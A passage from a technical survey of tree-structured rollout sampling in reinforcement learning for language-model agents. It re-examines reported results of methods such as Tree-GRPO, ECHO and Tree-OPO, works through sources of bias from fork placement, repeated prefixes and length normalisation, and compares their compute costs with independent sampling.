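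| Model | Single-hop, GRPO | Single-hop, Tree-GRPO | Multi-hop, GRPO | Multi-hop, GSPO | Multi-hop, Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.4 | 47.5 | 11.3 | 11.7 | 19.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.1 | 50.0 | 31.8 | 33.5 | 36.8 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 48.7 | 50.0 | 26.7 | 23.3 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.5 | 52.2 | 36.4 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.1 | 55.7 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 45.3 |

Tree-GRPO beat GRPO in all ten comparisons. The multi-hop gains were large for the three smallest models (5.0 to 10.1 points) but only 1.4 points for the 7-billion-parameter model. Tree-GRPO led GSPO by 1.1 points with the largest model, and GSPO was slightly ahead on single-hop questions with the 7-billion-parameter model (52.5 against 52.2). The tables don't show the spread across repeated training runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

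Small gains on single-hop questions fit the theory, because an agent that searches once and then answers has hardly any steps to compare. On multi-hop questions, Tree-GRPO also raised the average number of tool calls from 2.4 to 3.0. The limit in this set-up is three, so the trained agent searches as often as it can on almost every question, unless the count includes the final answer.

The web experiments used real web search and only 2,200 training questions. Ji and colleagues scored the answers by word overlap with the reference, on a scale of 0 to 100. Training Qwen2.5-14B with Tree-GRPO instead of GRPO raised its score from 65.4 to 67.8 on SimpleQA, from 12.4 to 12.8 on WebWalkerQA and from 2.4 to 2.6 on BrowseComp. The gain was larger only on GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants, where the score rose from 16.4 to 21.0. But the test used only 103 GAIA questions, and the score on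 the easiest level fell slightly. Ji and colleagues attribute the small improvements to a lack of suitable training data.

### The result with two rollouts

The most dramatic result comes from the smallest budget. These are multi-hop averages for Qwen2.5-3B, with budgets measured in complete rollouts:

| Budget | Independent rollouts | Tree shape $(M,N,L)$ | Tree rollouts | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
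| 2 | 14.9 | (1, 2, 1) | 3 | 31.6 |
| 4 | 31.8 | (2, 2, 1) | 6 | 36.8 |
| 8 | 31.4 | (2, 6, 1) | 14 | 36.4 |
| 16 | 33.9 | (4, 5, 1) | 24 | 37.3 |

With a budget of two, Tree-GRPO raised the score from 14.9 to 31.6. However, this run has only one tree, so the tree and the whole group contain the same rollouts. The two terms of the advantage are therefore identical, and their sum is twice ordinary GRPO's advantage. The gain comes from using ordinary GRPO credit on three rollouts that share prefixes instead of two that don't, and can't come from combining two levels of comparison.

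A third rollout makes a useful group, one with mixed rewards, more likely. If rollouts succeed independently with probability $p$, two have different rewards with probability $2p(1-p)$, and three have mixed rewards with probability $3p(1-p)$, which is 50% higher. Siblings that share a prefix tend to agree more often than independent rollouts, so the real increase is probably smaller.

An increase of that size seems too small to double accuracy by itself, but the baseline run had barely learned the task. It scored 14.9, slightly below the 15.8 that the instruction-tuned version of the model scored with prompting alone. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that GRPO with two rollouts reduces to a DPO-like contrast and works best when the model succeeds 30 to 70 per cent of the time. Below 10 per cent, most pairs are two failures. A model that starts with few successes may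 never improve, so a modest increase in signal could determine whether it learns. On single-hop questions, where early successes are more common, the same budget gave a gap of only 3.2 points.

### More samples or finer credit

Ji and colleagues tested each term of the advantage separately with Qwen2.5-3B, using two trees per question. The average gives Bamboogle, which has only 125 questions, the same weight as three test sets with thousands each, so the table also shows averages without it.

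| Advantage | $N=2$ | $N=2$, without Bamboogle | $N=6$ | $N=6$, without Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO on independent rollouts | 31.8 | 30.2 | 31.4 | 30.6 |
| Across-tree only | 33.8 | 32.8 | 33.4 | 33.1 |
| Within-tree only | Collapsed | Collapsed | 34.6 | 32.8 |
| Both | 36.8 | 34.6 | 36.4 | 34.4 |

Training on the within-tree term alone collapsed with two expansions per tree and worked with six. Ji and colleagues attribute the collapse to the unreliable baseline in such small trees. Trees whose answers were all right or all wrong probably contributed as well. With a success rate of 10 per cent and independent rollouts, a tree with three leaves contains both a success and a failure 27 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for seven leaves. When all three answers are wrong, the within-tree term can reward only the format.

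In both set-ups, the across-tree term alone gained 2.0 points over GRPO on independent rollouts, and adding the within-tree term gained another 3.0. The within-tree term's larger share depends on Bamboogle. Without Bamboogle, the across-tree term accounts for 2.6 of the 4.5 points gained with $N=2$ and 2.5 of the 3.7 points gained with $N=6$. The apparent advantage of the within-tree term over the across-tree term with $N=6$ also disappears, since it came from seven Bamboogle questions.

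The remaining gain from adding the within-tree term is fairly consistent. It was positive on each of the three larger test sets in both set-ups, by 0.4 to 2.4 points. Another run provides a check, because with one tree and five expansions the advantage again reduces to ordinary GRPO, this time on six rollouts. The model scored 33.6 in that run, close to the 33.8 from the across-tree term alone on six rollouts in two trees and well below the 36.8 from both terms.

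The two extra rollouts are unlikely to explain the whole two-point across-tree gain, since doubling the number of independent rollouts from four to eight didn't help (31.8 and 31.4). *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) shows that ordinary GRPO already gives step-level credit when rollouts share prefixes. The across-tree term therefore benefits from the tree's structure too, and the ablation measures only what a separate within-tree comparison adds.

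More leaves per tree should make the within-tree comparison more accurate, but beyond a point they didn't improve the results. With 24 rollouts per question, two trees with 12 leaves scored 35.3, compared with 37.3 for four trees with six leaves and 36.1 for eight trees with three. Ji and colleagues suggest that $N$ only needs to be about as large as the number of steps in a rollout, which is three or four for these questions. With a fixed number of rollouts, a larger $N$ means fewer trees, which limits the variety of first steps the model tries.

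The unit of branching affected the score more than either term. When Ji and colleagues started forks at random tokens instead of between agent steps, the multi-hop score fell from 36.8 to 22.2, below GRPO's 31.8. This run had the same tree shape and credit rule as the successful one, so neither extra rollouts nor within-tree credit guarantees a gain. Ji and colleagues suggest that forks in the middle of a step waste the budget and split the credit for a single decision.

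A simple control would show whether the within-tree term helps because of the tree. It would use the same six rollouts but compute that term of the advantage from two random groups of three, ignoring which tree each rollout came from. The number of samples and the typical size of the advantages would stay about the same. If accuracy stayed at 36.8, comparing rollouts with a shared prefix would not be the source of the gain. If it fell towards 33.8, the case for finer credit assignment would be much stronger.

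## Bias from fork placement and from repeated prefixes

The branches of a tree are not a fair sample of what the model would write. The sampler gives some prefixes extra continuations, so those prefixes appear several times in the training batch. Both the choice of prefixes and their repetition can distort the estimated values, or the weight that some text gets in the update. Few papers measure these effects. Calculations below that cite no paper are worked examples, so they show the cause and direction of an error but not its size in a real run.

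### Unequal leaf counts

Suppose the model writes two chains for a prompt, one correct and one wrong. Their mean reward is 0.5, so the correct chain has an advantage of +0.5 before any division by the standard deviation. The sampler then adds three branches to the wrong chain, and all three fail. Only one leaf in five is now correct, so the mean reward across leaves drops to 0.2 and the correct chain's advantage rises to +0.8, although the new branches contain no information about that chain.

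Averaging over many prompts doesn't remove the error if the selector tends to pick failing chains. For example, if two chains each succeed half the time and the sampler adds three failing branches whenever exactly one chain is wrong, the leaf mean is 1 in a quarter of cases, 0 in a quarter and 0.2 in half. The average is then 0.35 instead of 0.5. A selector that picked a chain at random would keep the average at 0.5 and only add noise.

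The error can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose the model chooses between three opening steps with equal probability, and their values are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.1. The true mean is 0.467, so the second opening is slightly worse than average. If the tree has four leaves below the third opening and one below each of the others, the expected leaf mean is 0.283. The second opening's advantage changes from −0.07 to +0.12, so ordinary GRPO on all six leaves makes that opening more likely.

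Averaging upward node by node, as TreeRPO does, restores the baseline. In the first example, the four leaves of the wrong chain average 0, and the two chains then average 0.5. But in the example with three openings, this isn't enough if the update still includes all four copies of the third opening. The update then pushes that opening down four times, which raises the probability of the second.

Weighting the leaves fixes both problems. Each leaf $i$ gets the weight

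$$w_i=\prod_f\frac{1}{n_f}$$

where the product covers the forks on the leaf's path and $n_f$ is the number of siblings at fork $f$. A leaf below one fork with four siblings has a weight of 1/4. The weighted mean of the rewards equals the node-by-node average, and if the loss uses the same weights, the copies of a prefix add up to one.

Node averaging also changes the noise. In the EPTree example, where S1 had five leaves and three of them shared S2, the variance of the leaf mean was between 0.2 and 0.44 times that of a single reward. With node averaging the range is 0.26 to 0.33, so the estimate is less noisy when S2 largely decides the result and noisier when it doesn't.

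Samplers that fork every chain equally often, such as EPTree, avoid unequal counts between chains. DART can fork anywhere in the tree, so its counts can differ. The information-gain sampler favours promising nodes, which would tend to raise a leaf mean. The initial chains provide a check for bias because they are ordinary samples from the model. Their mean reward should match the tree's estimate of the root value, averaged over a few hundred prompts.

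### Forks chosen by looking at the sampled text

A second bias arises when the selector picks a position because of what the model wrote there. Suppose a common token has probability 0.9 and leads to a correct answer 80 per cent of the time, and a rare token has probability 0.1 and leads to a correct answer 20 per cent of the time. The value before the choice is $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$.

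A surprisal selector forks here only if the model drew the rare token. The original branch then has a 20 per cent chance of success, and each of two fresh siblings has a 74 per cent chance. The expected success rate is 56 per cent across all three branches but 74 per cent across the two fresh siblings alone, so averaging only the siblings gives an unbiased estimate of the fork's value.

The gap of 0.18 affects the comparison at the fork less than its size suggests. With a baseline of 0.56, the original has an average advantage of −0.36 instead of −0.54, and each fresh sibling has +0.18 instead of 0. Because the model drew the fresh siblings from its own distribution, their extra 0.18 has no effect on the update on average and adds only noise. The update still moves probability towards the better token, about 3.7 times as strongly as an update from three fresh siblings, because the rare token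 is always among the branches.

The bias in the value of text before the fork is less obvious. In nine cases out of ten, the model draws the common token, the selector forks somewhere later, and the earlier text gets credit for outcomes that average 0.8. In the tenth case, the selector forks at the rare token, and the earlier text gets credit for an average of 0.56. Overall, the earlier text's estimated value is 0.776, above its true value of 0.74. Leaving the original out of the average raises the estimate further, to 0.794. Training in effect values the earlier text as though the model could take back its unlikely mistakes. When the rare token is the better one, the estimate is too low instead.

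Only the original chains' own rewards are unbiased for the earlier text, but a single reward is so noisy that using it instead of the tree estimate could easily do more harm than a bias of 0.04. A better baseline for the comparison at the fork takes little compute. The original's baseline comes from the fresh siblings, and each fresh sibling's baseline comes from the other fresh siblings. Fixing fork positions before generation avoids both errors. Choosing them by next-token entropy is a partial solution. The entropy at a position doesn't depend on the token drawn there, but whether it is the highest in the finished chain depends on all the tokens generated afterwards.

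### Can a bad selector corrupt training?

*Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* claims that a miscalibrated belief "wastes a fork but cannot corrupt training", because the belief only chooses fork positions and credit comes from verified outcomes. A bad belief indeed can't make a wrong answer count as correct. But the method forks just before the step that moved the original chain's belief, so the fork position depends on the sampled text.

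The baseline determines whether the bias affects the sibling comparison. The credit rule subtracts a "sibling-group mean", but the paper doesn't state whether this mean includes the original branch. All 12 outputs in its tree, including the four original chains, count as scored rollouts. The paper also describes keeping the original branch as TreeRL's scheme, and TreeRL's parent value includes every leaf below the parent. The mean therefore probably includes the original branch, in which case the calculation with 0.56 applies.

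The size of the bias depends on how unusual the original step was. If nearly every continuation would take the same step and shift the belief in the same way, the original is a typical sibling and there is no bias. If the step was a rare slip, the bias can be as large as in the example. The claim is therefore too strong. However, belief-shift forks mostly matched or beat midpoint forks in training, which suggests that the bias did little harm in practice, since a midpoint fork's position depends on the sampled text only through its length.

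Training logs are enough to measure this bias. At every fork, the program records the original's reward and the mean reward of the fresh siblings, then averages the difference across forks. In the belief-shift set-up, 32 prompts with four forks each give 128 comparisons per step before filtering, so after 20 steps the standard error is at most about 1.2 percentage points. With randomly placed forks, the average difference should be close to zero. It can also be near zero because lucky and unlucky originals offset each other, so it helps to split the forks by the selector's score.

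### More training on forked states

The expected reward weights each state by how often the model reaches it, and forking changes those weights. Suppose one output in ten reaches a difficult state X, and the sampler forks every such output into three. Every ten initial chains then produce three outputs with X and nine without. X appears in 25 per cent of the training outputs but only 10 per cent of the outputs the model produces without forking.

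This would mostly change the speed of learning if the model could learn each state's best action separately, but all states share the same parameters. Suppose an update teaches the model a habit that raises success by 0.4 at X and lowers it by 0.1 everywhere else. At the true frequencies, the habit changes overall success by $0.1\times0.4-0.9\times0.1=-0.05$. At the training frequencies, the change appears to be $0.25\times0.4-0.75\times0.1=+0.025$, so training reinforces the habit even though it makes the model worse.

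The leaf weights $w_i$ correct this as well, since each of the three branches then counts as a third of an output. They also remove some of the extra emphasis on open decisions that forking is meant to provide, so using them isn't always an improvement. One way to decide whether to use them is to plot the success rates of the initial chains and the forked outputs separately. If the forked outputs improve while the initial chains stagnate, the emphasis has probably shifted too far.

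### Forcing the most probable tokens

The fresh siblings in these examples come from ordinary sampling, but some methods choose the first token of each branch by rule. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) do this in *ECHO* for test-time reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on problems without reference answers and treats the majority answer among its own outputs as correct. They found that an earlier tree method that forked at high-entropy positions used most of its branches on a few chains, and they designed ECHO to spread the branches out.

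Apart from small constants, the number of branches at position $t$ is

$$B_t=\text{clip}\Big(\text{round}\Big(B_{\min}+\alpha\frac{H_t-H_{\text{low}}}{H_{\text{high}}-H_{\text{low}}}-\gamma\frac{C_t-s}{|s|}\Big),B_{\min},B_{\max}\Big)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy at that position, and a warm-up run supplies its usual range, from $H_{\text{low}}$ to $H_{\text{high}}$. $C_t$ is a smoothed average of the probabilities of the top tokens, $s$ is a reference level for it, and $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ set the influence of each part. The fork is wide when entropy is high and confidence is low. ECHO then starts a branch from each of the $B_t$ most probable tokens. It stops a branch early if its confidence falls too low or keeps declining, or if its entropy keeps jumping.

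Taking the top two tokens in the earlier example gives one branch worth 0.8 and one worth 0.2. Their mean is 0.5, but the position's value is 0.74. The rare token makes up half of the branches instead of a tenth, and the update towards the common token is nearly three times as strong as it should be.

With more than two tokens, the update can make the best one less likely. Suppose three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and success rates 0.6, 0.2 and 0.9. A fork into the two most probable tokens never samples the third, which has the highest success rate. The update raises the first token's probability and lowers the second's, and the third's falls slightly too. Ordinary sampling would raise the third token's probability on average.

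In test-time training, forced tokens can also change the label. Suppose one of three tokens has probability 0.6 and leads to the answer 7, while the other two have probability 0.2 each and lead to 3. Most ordinary samples would give 7. A fork with one branch per token produces two votes for 3 and one for 7, so training treats 7 as wrong. Early stopping also distorts the share of correct outputs. If half of all outputs from a prefix are correct and the program stops half of the wrong ones before they finish, 67 per cent of the finished outputs are correct.

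GRPO's probability ratio doesn't correct for forced tokens. It compares two probabilities that a model assigns to a token, but the sampler picked the forced token with probability 1. ECHO records the log probabilities of the branching tokens, but Zhao and colleagues use them only for diagnostics.

Weighting each forced branch by its token's probability, in both the baseline and the loss, corrects the bias. In the two-token example, this gives a baseline of $0.9\times0.8+0.1\times0.2=0.74$ and the correct average update. If the forced tokens don't cover the whole distribution, the sampler can draw one extra branch from the remaining tokens and weight it by their combined probability. Logging the combined probability of the forced tokens at each fork shows how much of the distribution is missing from the tree. The simplest alternative is to draw the siblings normally and accept that some will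 start with the same token.

ECHO's results don't show how much the forced tokens matter. Trained on AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B solved an average of 55.3 per cent of problems at least once in 16 attempts with ECHO, compared with 50.6 per cent with the earlier entropy-based tree. Removing ECHO's tree component lowered the score on all five benchmarks, but the branch widths, the token choice and the early stopping were all removed together. The size of the drop is also hard to trust, because the full method scores 54.3 per cent on AIME 2025 in the ablation but 33.3 per cent in the main results.

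### Prefixes of unequal difficulty

Some training groups mix outputs that start from different prefixes. *Tree-OPO* (Huang, Nguyen and Zimmer, 2025) trains a student model this way. A stronger teacher model first runs a tree search on GSM8K problems, with 16 rollouts per problem and at most five steps in each. The method stores every prefix of the resulting solutions, about 160,000 in all. During training, a 1.5-billion-parameter student completes randomly chosen prefixes and gets a reward of 1 for a correct answer. The loss includes only the text the student writes.

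Later prefixes are usually easier because the teacher has already completed more of the task. Suppose the student succeeds 90 per cent of the time from one prefix and 10 per cent from another. If the baseline is their shared mean of 0.5, a success counts as +0.5 from either prefix. If the baseline is each prefix's own success rate, a success counts as +0.1 from the easy prefix and +0.9 from the hard one.

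Huang and colleagues say that the shared mean biases the advantages. But their first lemma, a standard result, shows that any fixed baseline that depends only on the prefix, including a constant, leaves the expected gradient unchanged. Replacing the shared mean does reduce the noise. In the example, the average squared advantage falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

Their method, staged advantage estimation, subtracts a separate baseline for each prefix and then centres the results on zero:

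$$a'_i=r_i-\alpha V(p_i),\qquad a_i=a'_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}a'_j$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of output $i$, $p_i$ is its prefix, $N$ is the size of the group and $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. The main version of $V(p)$ is the success rate of the student's rollouts in the subtree below $p$. An optimistic version sets $V(p)$ to 1 if any of these rollouts succeeded, and a pessimistic version sets it to 1 only if all of them did.

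They also formulate the advantages as an optimisation problem. The advantages must be as close as possible to the rewards while averaging zero, staying within a size limit and respecting the order of the tree. If an output from an early prefix fails and one from a later prefix on the same path succeeds, the success must get the higher advantage. If two siblings both fail but a deeper output below one of them succeeds, the failure at that sibling must get the lower advantage, since the student had a better chance there.

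The theoretical version of this problem allows ties, so its solution is the reward minus the group mean. This solution meets every condition without adjustment because successes already rank above failures and two failed siblings tie. The experiments instead required a gap of 0.01 and fixed the overall size of the advantages, which gives almost exactly GRPO's usual standardised rewards.

| Starting points | Baseline | GSM8K, % correct |
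|---|---|---|
| Whole problems | Ordinary GRPO | 76.27 |
| Teacher prefixes | Group mean only | 75.66 |
| Teacher prefixes | Success rate below the prefix | 77.63 |
| Teacher prefixes | Optimisation with a gap of 0.01 | 76.69 |
| Teacher prefixes | Optimistic | 70.58 |
| Teacher prefixes | Pessimistic | 67.40 |

The GSM8K test set has 1,319 problems, so each score has a standard error of about 1.2 points. The success-rate baseline may be better than the group mean, but a gap of 2 points is weak evidence. The optimisation run and the group-mean run should have nearly identical advantages if the group-mean run used GRPO's usual formula, yet their scores differ by 1 point, which gives a rough idea of how much scores vary by chance.

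The optimistic and pessimistic baselines perform too poorly for chance in the test set to explain. According to the lemma, a bad baseline should add noise but not bias, as long as it doesn't depend on the output's own reward. If the subtree includes the output being scored and $\alpha=1$, the optimistic baseline is 1 for every success, so every success has a raw advantage of 0. A failure from a prefix that never led to a success also has a raw advantage of 0, so it gets the same credit as a success.

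The success-rate baseline has a weaker form of the same fault. When a prefix has only one rollout, the baseline equals its reward, so the raw advantage is always zero. Excluding the scored output from its own baseline solves this, though such prefixes then need a different baseline, such as the average for their depth.

The subtree can also make a prefix look too easy. Suppose the student succeeds 20 per cent of the time from $p$ and 80 per cent from the teacher's next step. With one rollout from each, the estimated value of $p$ averages 0.5 instead of 0.2. The average advantage at each depth should be close to zero, so reporting it is a useful test. The method also optimises success from the teacher's prefixes, while at test time the student has to write the early steps itself, and this test can't detect that problem.

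### How often a repeated prefix should count

In an ordinary tree, every leaf adds its own copy of the shared prefix to the training batch, but the policy gradient counts each draw from the model once. If the model wrote a prefix once and the sampler later added three more endings, the batch contains four copies of a prefix that should count only once. If four independent outputs happen to begin with the same words, the model drew that prefix four times, and all four copies should count.

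Suppose a prefix is worth 0.2 more than the baseline and has four leaves below it. The common treatments give it very different total pushes:

| Treatment | Push per copy | Total push |
|---|---|---|
| Train on every copy, which weights the prefix by its leaves | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Divide each copy by the square root of the leaf count | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Count the prefix once | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Mask the prefix | 0 | 0 |

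An unforked chain with the same advantage would get 0.2 under any of the first three treatments, so counting once matches ordinary sampling. Giving heavily forked prefixes more weight is still arguably justified, because more leaves make their values more accurate. TreeRL's square root is a compromise between the two approaches. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* also uses the square root and trains on each output as a separate sequence, so a prefix with three leaves gets $3/\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times its credit.

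In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) count shared tokens once per rollout. They train agents that run inside a harness, such as Claude Code, which is software that manages an agent's tools and context. The trees are a side effect of how the harness works. When it shortens the context, for example, later model calls no longer continue the earlier text exactly. A proxy records every call, and the training program attaches each one to the longest matching history. The branches all get the attempt's final reward because they are parts of a single attempt rather than competing alternatives.

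Song and colleagues count shared tokens once per attempt so that attempts with more branches don't get too much weight. Suppose a successful attempt with one branch and a failed attempt with three begin with the same action, and their advantages are +1 and −1. If the update includes every copy of the action, its advantages sum to −2. Counting the action once per attempt gives zero, which is right because it led to one success and one failure. Their experiments vary the harness, the algorithm and the starting model, but don't test this rule separately.

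Another of their filters, which discards attempts with too many branches, could also introduce bias. The excess branches usually come from repeated or failed generation. Suppose two of eight attempts succeed and the filter removes two of the six failures. If this happens before the program computes the group mean it uses as a baseline, the mean rises from 0.25 to 0.33. The discarded attempts also get no penalty for the behaviour that made them branch. Logging the success rate before and after the filter would show how much the filter changes the baseline.

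Masking the shared prefix is the most cautious treatment. *Z-1* (2026), by the Zioneer Robot Team, applies it to a model that controls a simulated robot arm in household tasks. One rollout moves the arm towards the object, the program copies the simulator's state, and the other rollouts in the group start from that copy. The loss excludes the shared approach so that identical actions don't get credit from different outcomes.

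Masking a prefix that the whole group shares loses almost no training signal. The group has no alternative prefix to compare it with, and the advantages normally sum to zero, so their effects on the prefix would cancel in the first update anyway. *Z-1* has one exception. When every rollout succeeds, it rewards faster ones by subtracting the group's lowest return from each return. Returns of 1, 0.9 and 0.8 then give advantages of +0.2, +0.1 and 0. Without the mask, the shared prefix would be reinforced with a total advantage of +0.3 only because some rollouts finished faster than others.

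Masking a prefix loses information when only part of the group shares it, because rollouts with that prefix can then be compared with rollouts that began differently. The tree version of *Z-1* therefore masks only the segment that all rollouts share. On a task of turning on a tap, it reached a higher success rate than the version with a single fork, and both beat ordinary GRPO. But the tree version was sometimes unstable in other runs, and the comparison covers only one task, so it doesn't settle which treatment is better.

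### Dividing the loss by output length

Even when sibling advantages add up to zero, the loss can leave a push on their shared prefix. The cause is the division by output length in GRPO's original formula, which ECHO's objective keeps. Suppose two siblings have advantages of +1 and −1 and are 100 and 200 tokens long. Each shared token gets

$$\frac{1}{100}-\frac{1}{200}=+0.005$$

If the shared prefix is 80 tokens long, its total push is +0.4. The winning ending has only 20 tokens, each with a push of +0.01, for a total of +0.2. The shared prefix is therefore reinforced twice as much as the winning ending. If the failed output were the shorter one, the same prefix would get a total push of −0.4.

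The sign depends only on which sibling was shorter. If correct answers tend to be shorter than wrong ones, training keeps reinforcing the text before the forks, whether it is good or bad. Dividing each output's loss by the same number, such as the total number of tokens in the batch, restores the cancellation. Masking the prefix also works when the whole group shares it.

In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind*, standard GRPO, which averages over each output first, scored far below the paper's own update, which weights all tokens equally. This suggests that how tokens are weighted may matter, but the two updates also had different clipping limits, so the experiment can't show how much of the gap each difference caused.

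A unit test can catch this error before training starts. The test uses two made-up siblings of different lengths that share a prefix and have advantages of +1 and −1. At the first update, with any KL penalty switched off, the gradient from the shared tokens should be zero up to rounding error. Repeating the test with three siblings on one branch and one on another shows whether the code counts each prefix as often as intended. The same test would also catch advantages applied to the wrong tokens, the bug that sharply lowered accuracy in the *EPIG-Tree* experiments.

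## Costs, and fair comparison with independent samples

Generating a tree of outputs takes fewer tokens than generating the same number of outputs independently, because the model generates each shared prefix only once. But using a tree can increase the resources needed for other parts of a training run.

### The costs of one small tree

Suppose the model writes four chains, each one unit long, and the sampler forks each chain halfway into two new continuations. The four chains take four units of generation and the eight continuations take half a unit each, so the tree gives 12 rollouts for eight units, while independent sampling gives only eight. The belief-shift experiments used the same tree shape for their midpoint baseline.

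| Cost | 8 independent rollouts | 12 independent rollouts | 12 rollouts from the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text generated | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Text in the update, with prefixes repeated | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Text in the update, with each prefix processed once | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| Outputs to grade | 8 | 12 | 12 |
| Shortest possible wait for generation | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |

The second round of generation makes the tree take longer to complete. In practice, it can take even longer if the sampler starts the second round only after every chain in the batch has finished, because one very long chain then delays all the others.

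Grading takes almost no time when a program compares two numbers, but the four extra outputs add more time when each one has to be run through a test suite or judged by a second model.

For an agent, the tree also needs fewer tool calls than independent samples, because its branches share the calls in their prefix. This saving disappears if the program has to repeat those calls to restore the environment's state at the fork.

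Finally, storing prefixes takes memory. During generation, the inference engine stores vectors called keys and values for every token so far. For a model with 28 layers, four key-value heads per layer and 128 numbers per head, at two bytes per number, each token takes about 57 kilobytes, so a 7,000-token prefix takes about 0.4 gigabytes. Sibling branches can share one copy. Between rounds, the engine must either keep that copy or delete it and process the prefix again. Processing a prefix is much faster than generating it, because the hardware can handle many tokens at once, but the time still adds up for long agent histories.

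### Tree-GRPO's budget formula

Ji and colleagues give a formula for the expected sampling budget of Tree-GRPO, where $B$ is the budget of one complete rollout:

$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{tree}}]=MB+\frac{LNB}{2}$$

The second term is missing a factor of $M$. The sampler expands $N$ nodes in each of the $M$ trees, so it adds $MLN$ branches, and each takes half a rollout on average. The formula should be

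$$\mathbb{E}[B_{\text{tree}}]=MB+\frac{MLNB}{2}$$

The corrected version fits the budgets in the experiments much better:

| Shape $(M,N,L)$ | Stated budget | Formula as printed | Corrected formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2, 1) | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| (2, 6, 1) | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| (4, 5, 1) | 16 | 6.5 | 14 |

The printed formula underestimates the default tree's budget by a quarter. The largest tree used slightly less than its stated budget, so that comparison was a little unfavourable to Tree-GRPO.

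A new branch takes half a rollout's steps on average, but a smaller share of its tool calls. Suppose an agent searches three times and then answers. Branches that fork after the first, second and third search have two, one and no searches left to run, an average of one out of three. If new branches are as long as the originals, the default tree's six rollouts take as many steps as four independent rollouts, but only as many searches as 3.3 independent rollouts.

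Ji and colleagues also claim that their method beats independent rollouts with a quarter of the budget. The default tree did beat 16 independent rollouts on multi-hop questions. It trained on only six rollouts per question, so extra training compute can't explain its lead.

### When the saving stops at the sampler

Most training programs turn the tree back into separate sequences before the update. Each sequence contains the full prefix, so the program processes the shared text once per leaf.

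Hou and colleagues matched TreeRL and its baseline on generated tokens, but they acknowledge that TreeRL used more training compute. With 16 prompts per step, TreeRL's update contained 480 outputs and the baseline's contained 256. In their sampling test, 16 independent chains contained 19,858 tokens, or about 1,240 each. If the 30 tree outputs were equally long, the update would process roughly 37,000 tokens per prompt, nearly twice as many as the baseline's. The model generated only 22,268 tokens for the tree, but the update repeats the shared prefixes in each output. The belief-shift runs repeated shared prefixes in the same way.

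Training on a token takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it, because the backward pass needs about twice as much as the forward pass. By this measure, 12 independent rollouts take $12+3\times12=48$ units, and the small tree takes $8+3\times12=44$, only 8 per cent less. Processing each prefix once during training would reduce the tree's total to $8+3\times8=32$ units, a third less than the independent rollouts.

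Elapsed time can look very different, because generation uses the hardware much less efficiently than training does. Ji and colleagues say that rollouts take up most of the training time for agents. Faster sampling then helps a lot, even if the update takes just as long. A short trial that times the two phases separately will show which one is worth optimising.

### Processing a shared prefix once

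The cache that speeds up generation isn't enough for training. As *PrefixFlow* (2026) explains, the tokens after a fork attend to the prefix, so their loss also produces gradients for the prefix computation. The training program has to collect these gradients from every branch. *PrefixFlow* does this for prompts, with one forward pass and one backward pass through the shared prompt for the whole group.

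Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Tree Training*, handle trees with any number of forks. On the example tree with outputs a1, a2, b1 and b2, their method works like this:

1. Write the pieces in one sequence: prompt, A, a1, a2, B, b1, b2.
2. Let each token attend only to earlier text on its own path. The tokens of a2 can see the prompt and A, but not a1.
3. Number positions along each path, so that a2 starts at the same position as a1.
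4. Run one forward and one backward pass, with a weight on each token's loss.

Some models also contain recurrent layers, which pass a running state from one token to the next. For these layers, the program must start a2 from the state at the end of A, not the state at the end of a1.

The weights in the last step make the result equal to ordinary training. If $K$ is the number of outputs, $\ell_t$ is the loss on token $t$ and $g_t$ is the number of outputs that contain this token, then

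$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in k}\ell_t=\sum_t\frac{g_t}{K}\,\ell_t$$

The left side goes through the outputs one by one, and the right side goes through each distinct token once. In the example, tokens in A get a weight of 1/2 and tokens in a1 get 1/4. Other weights are just as easy to use. For instance, a weight of 1 on every token counts each prefix once.

The equation assumes that a token has the same loss in every output that contains it. This holds when all the branches belong to a single agent run with one reward. Under ordinary GRPO, however, the tokens of A have different advantages in the two outputs that contain them. The program can still compute their probabilities once, but it has to calculate the clipped loss for each advantage and add the results. *psRL* (2026) uses an advantage mask to keep the outputs' advantages separate. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes splitting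 the merged tree back into individual outputs after the forward pass and computing the loss for each.

A large tree may not fit in a GPU's memory. *Tree Training* gives an example of a tree with 83,000 distinct tokens and a GPU with room for only 60,000. Storing each branch as a separate sequence would take 164,000 tokens in total. Splitting the tree into smaller trees that each repeat the text above them reduces the total to 102,000. Wang and colleagues avoid the repetition, and reduce it to 83,000, by passing stored keys and values down to the lower parts of the tree and gradients back up.

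### How large the speed-up can be

The total length of the outputs divided by the amount of distinct text gives a rough upper limit on the speed-up. The limit is 1.5 for the small tree with 12 rollouts, about 1.7 for TreeRL's trees and 2.0 for the tree with 83,000 distinct tokens.

The published speed-ups are much larger. Wang and colleagues report up to 6.2 times faster training in their abstract, although their list of contributions calls the same figure an average. *The MiniMax-M2 Series*, written by the models' own developer, claims up to 40 times. Speed-ups of this size need far more repeated text than a typical reasoning tree contains. Agent logs can contain that much if the program stores the whole history again at every turn. With $n$ turns of equal length, the stored text is $(n+1)/2$ times as long as the distinct text, so 79 turns would give a factor of 40. Those savings depend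 on how the program records a single run, and a tree of a few sibling branches will save far less.

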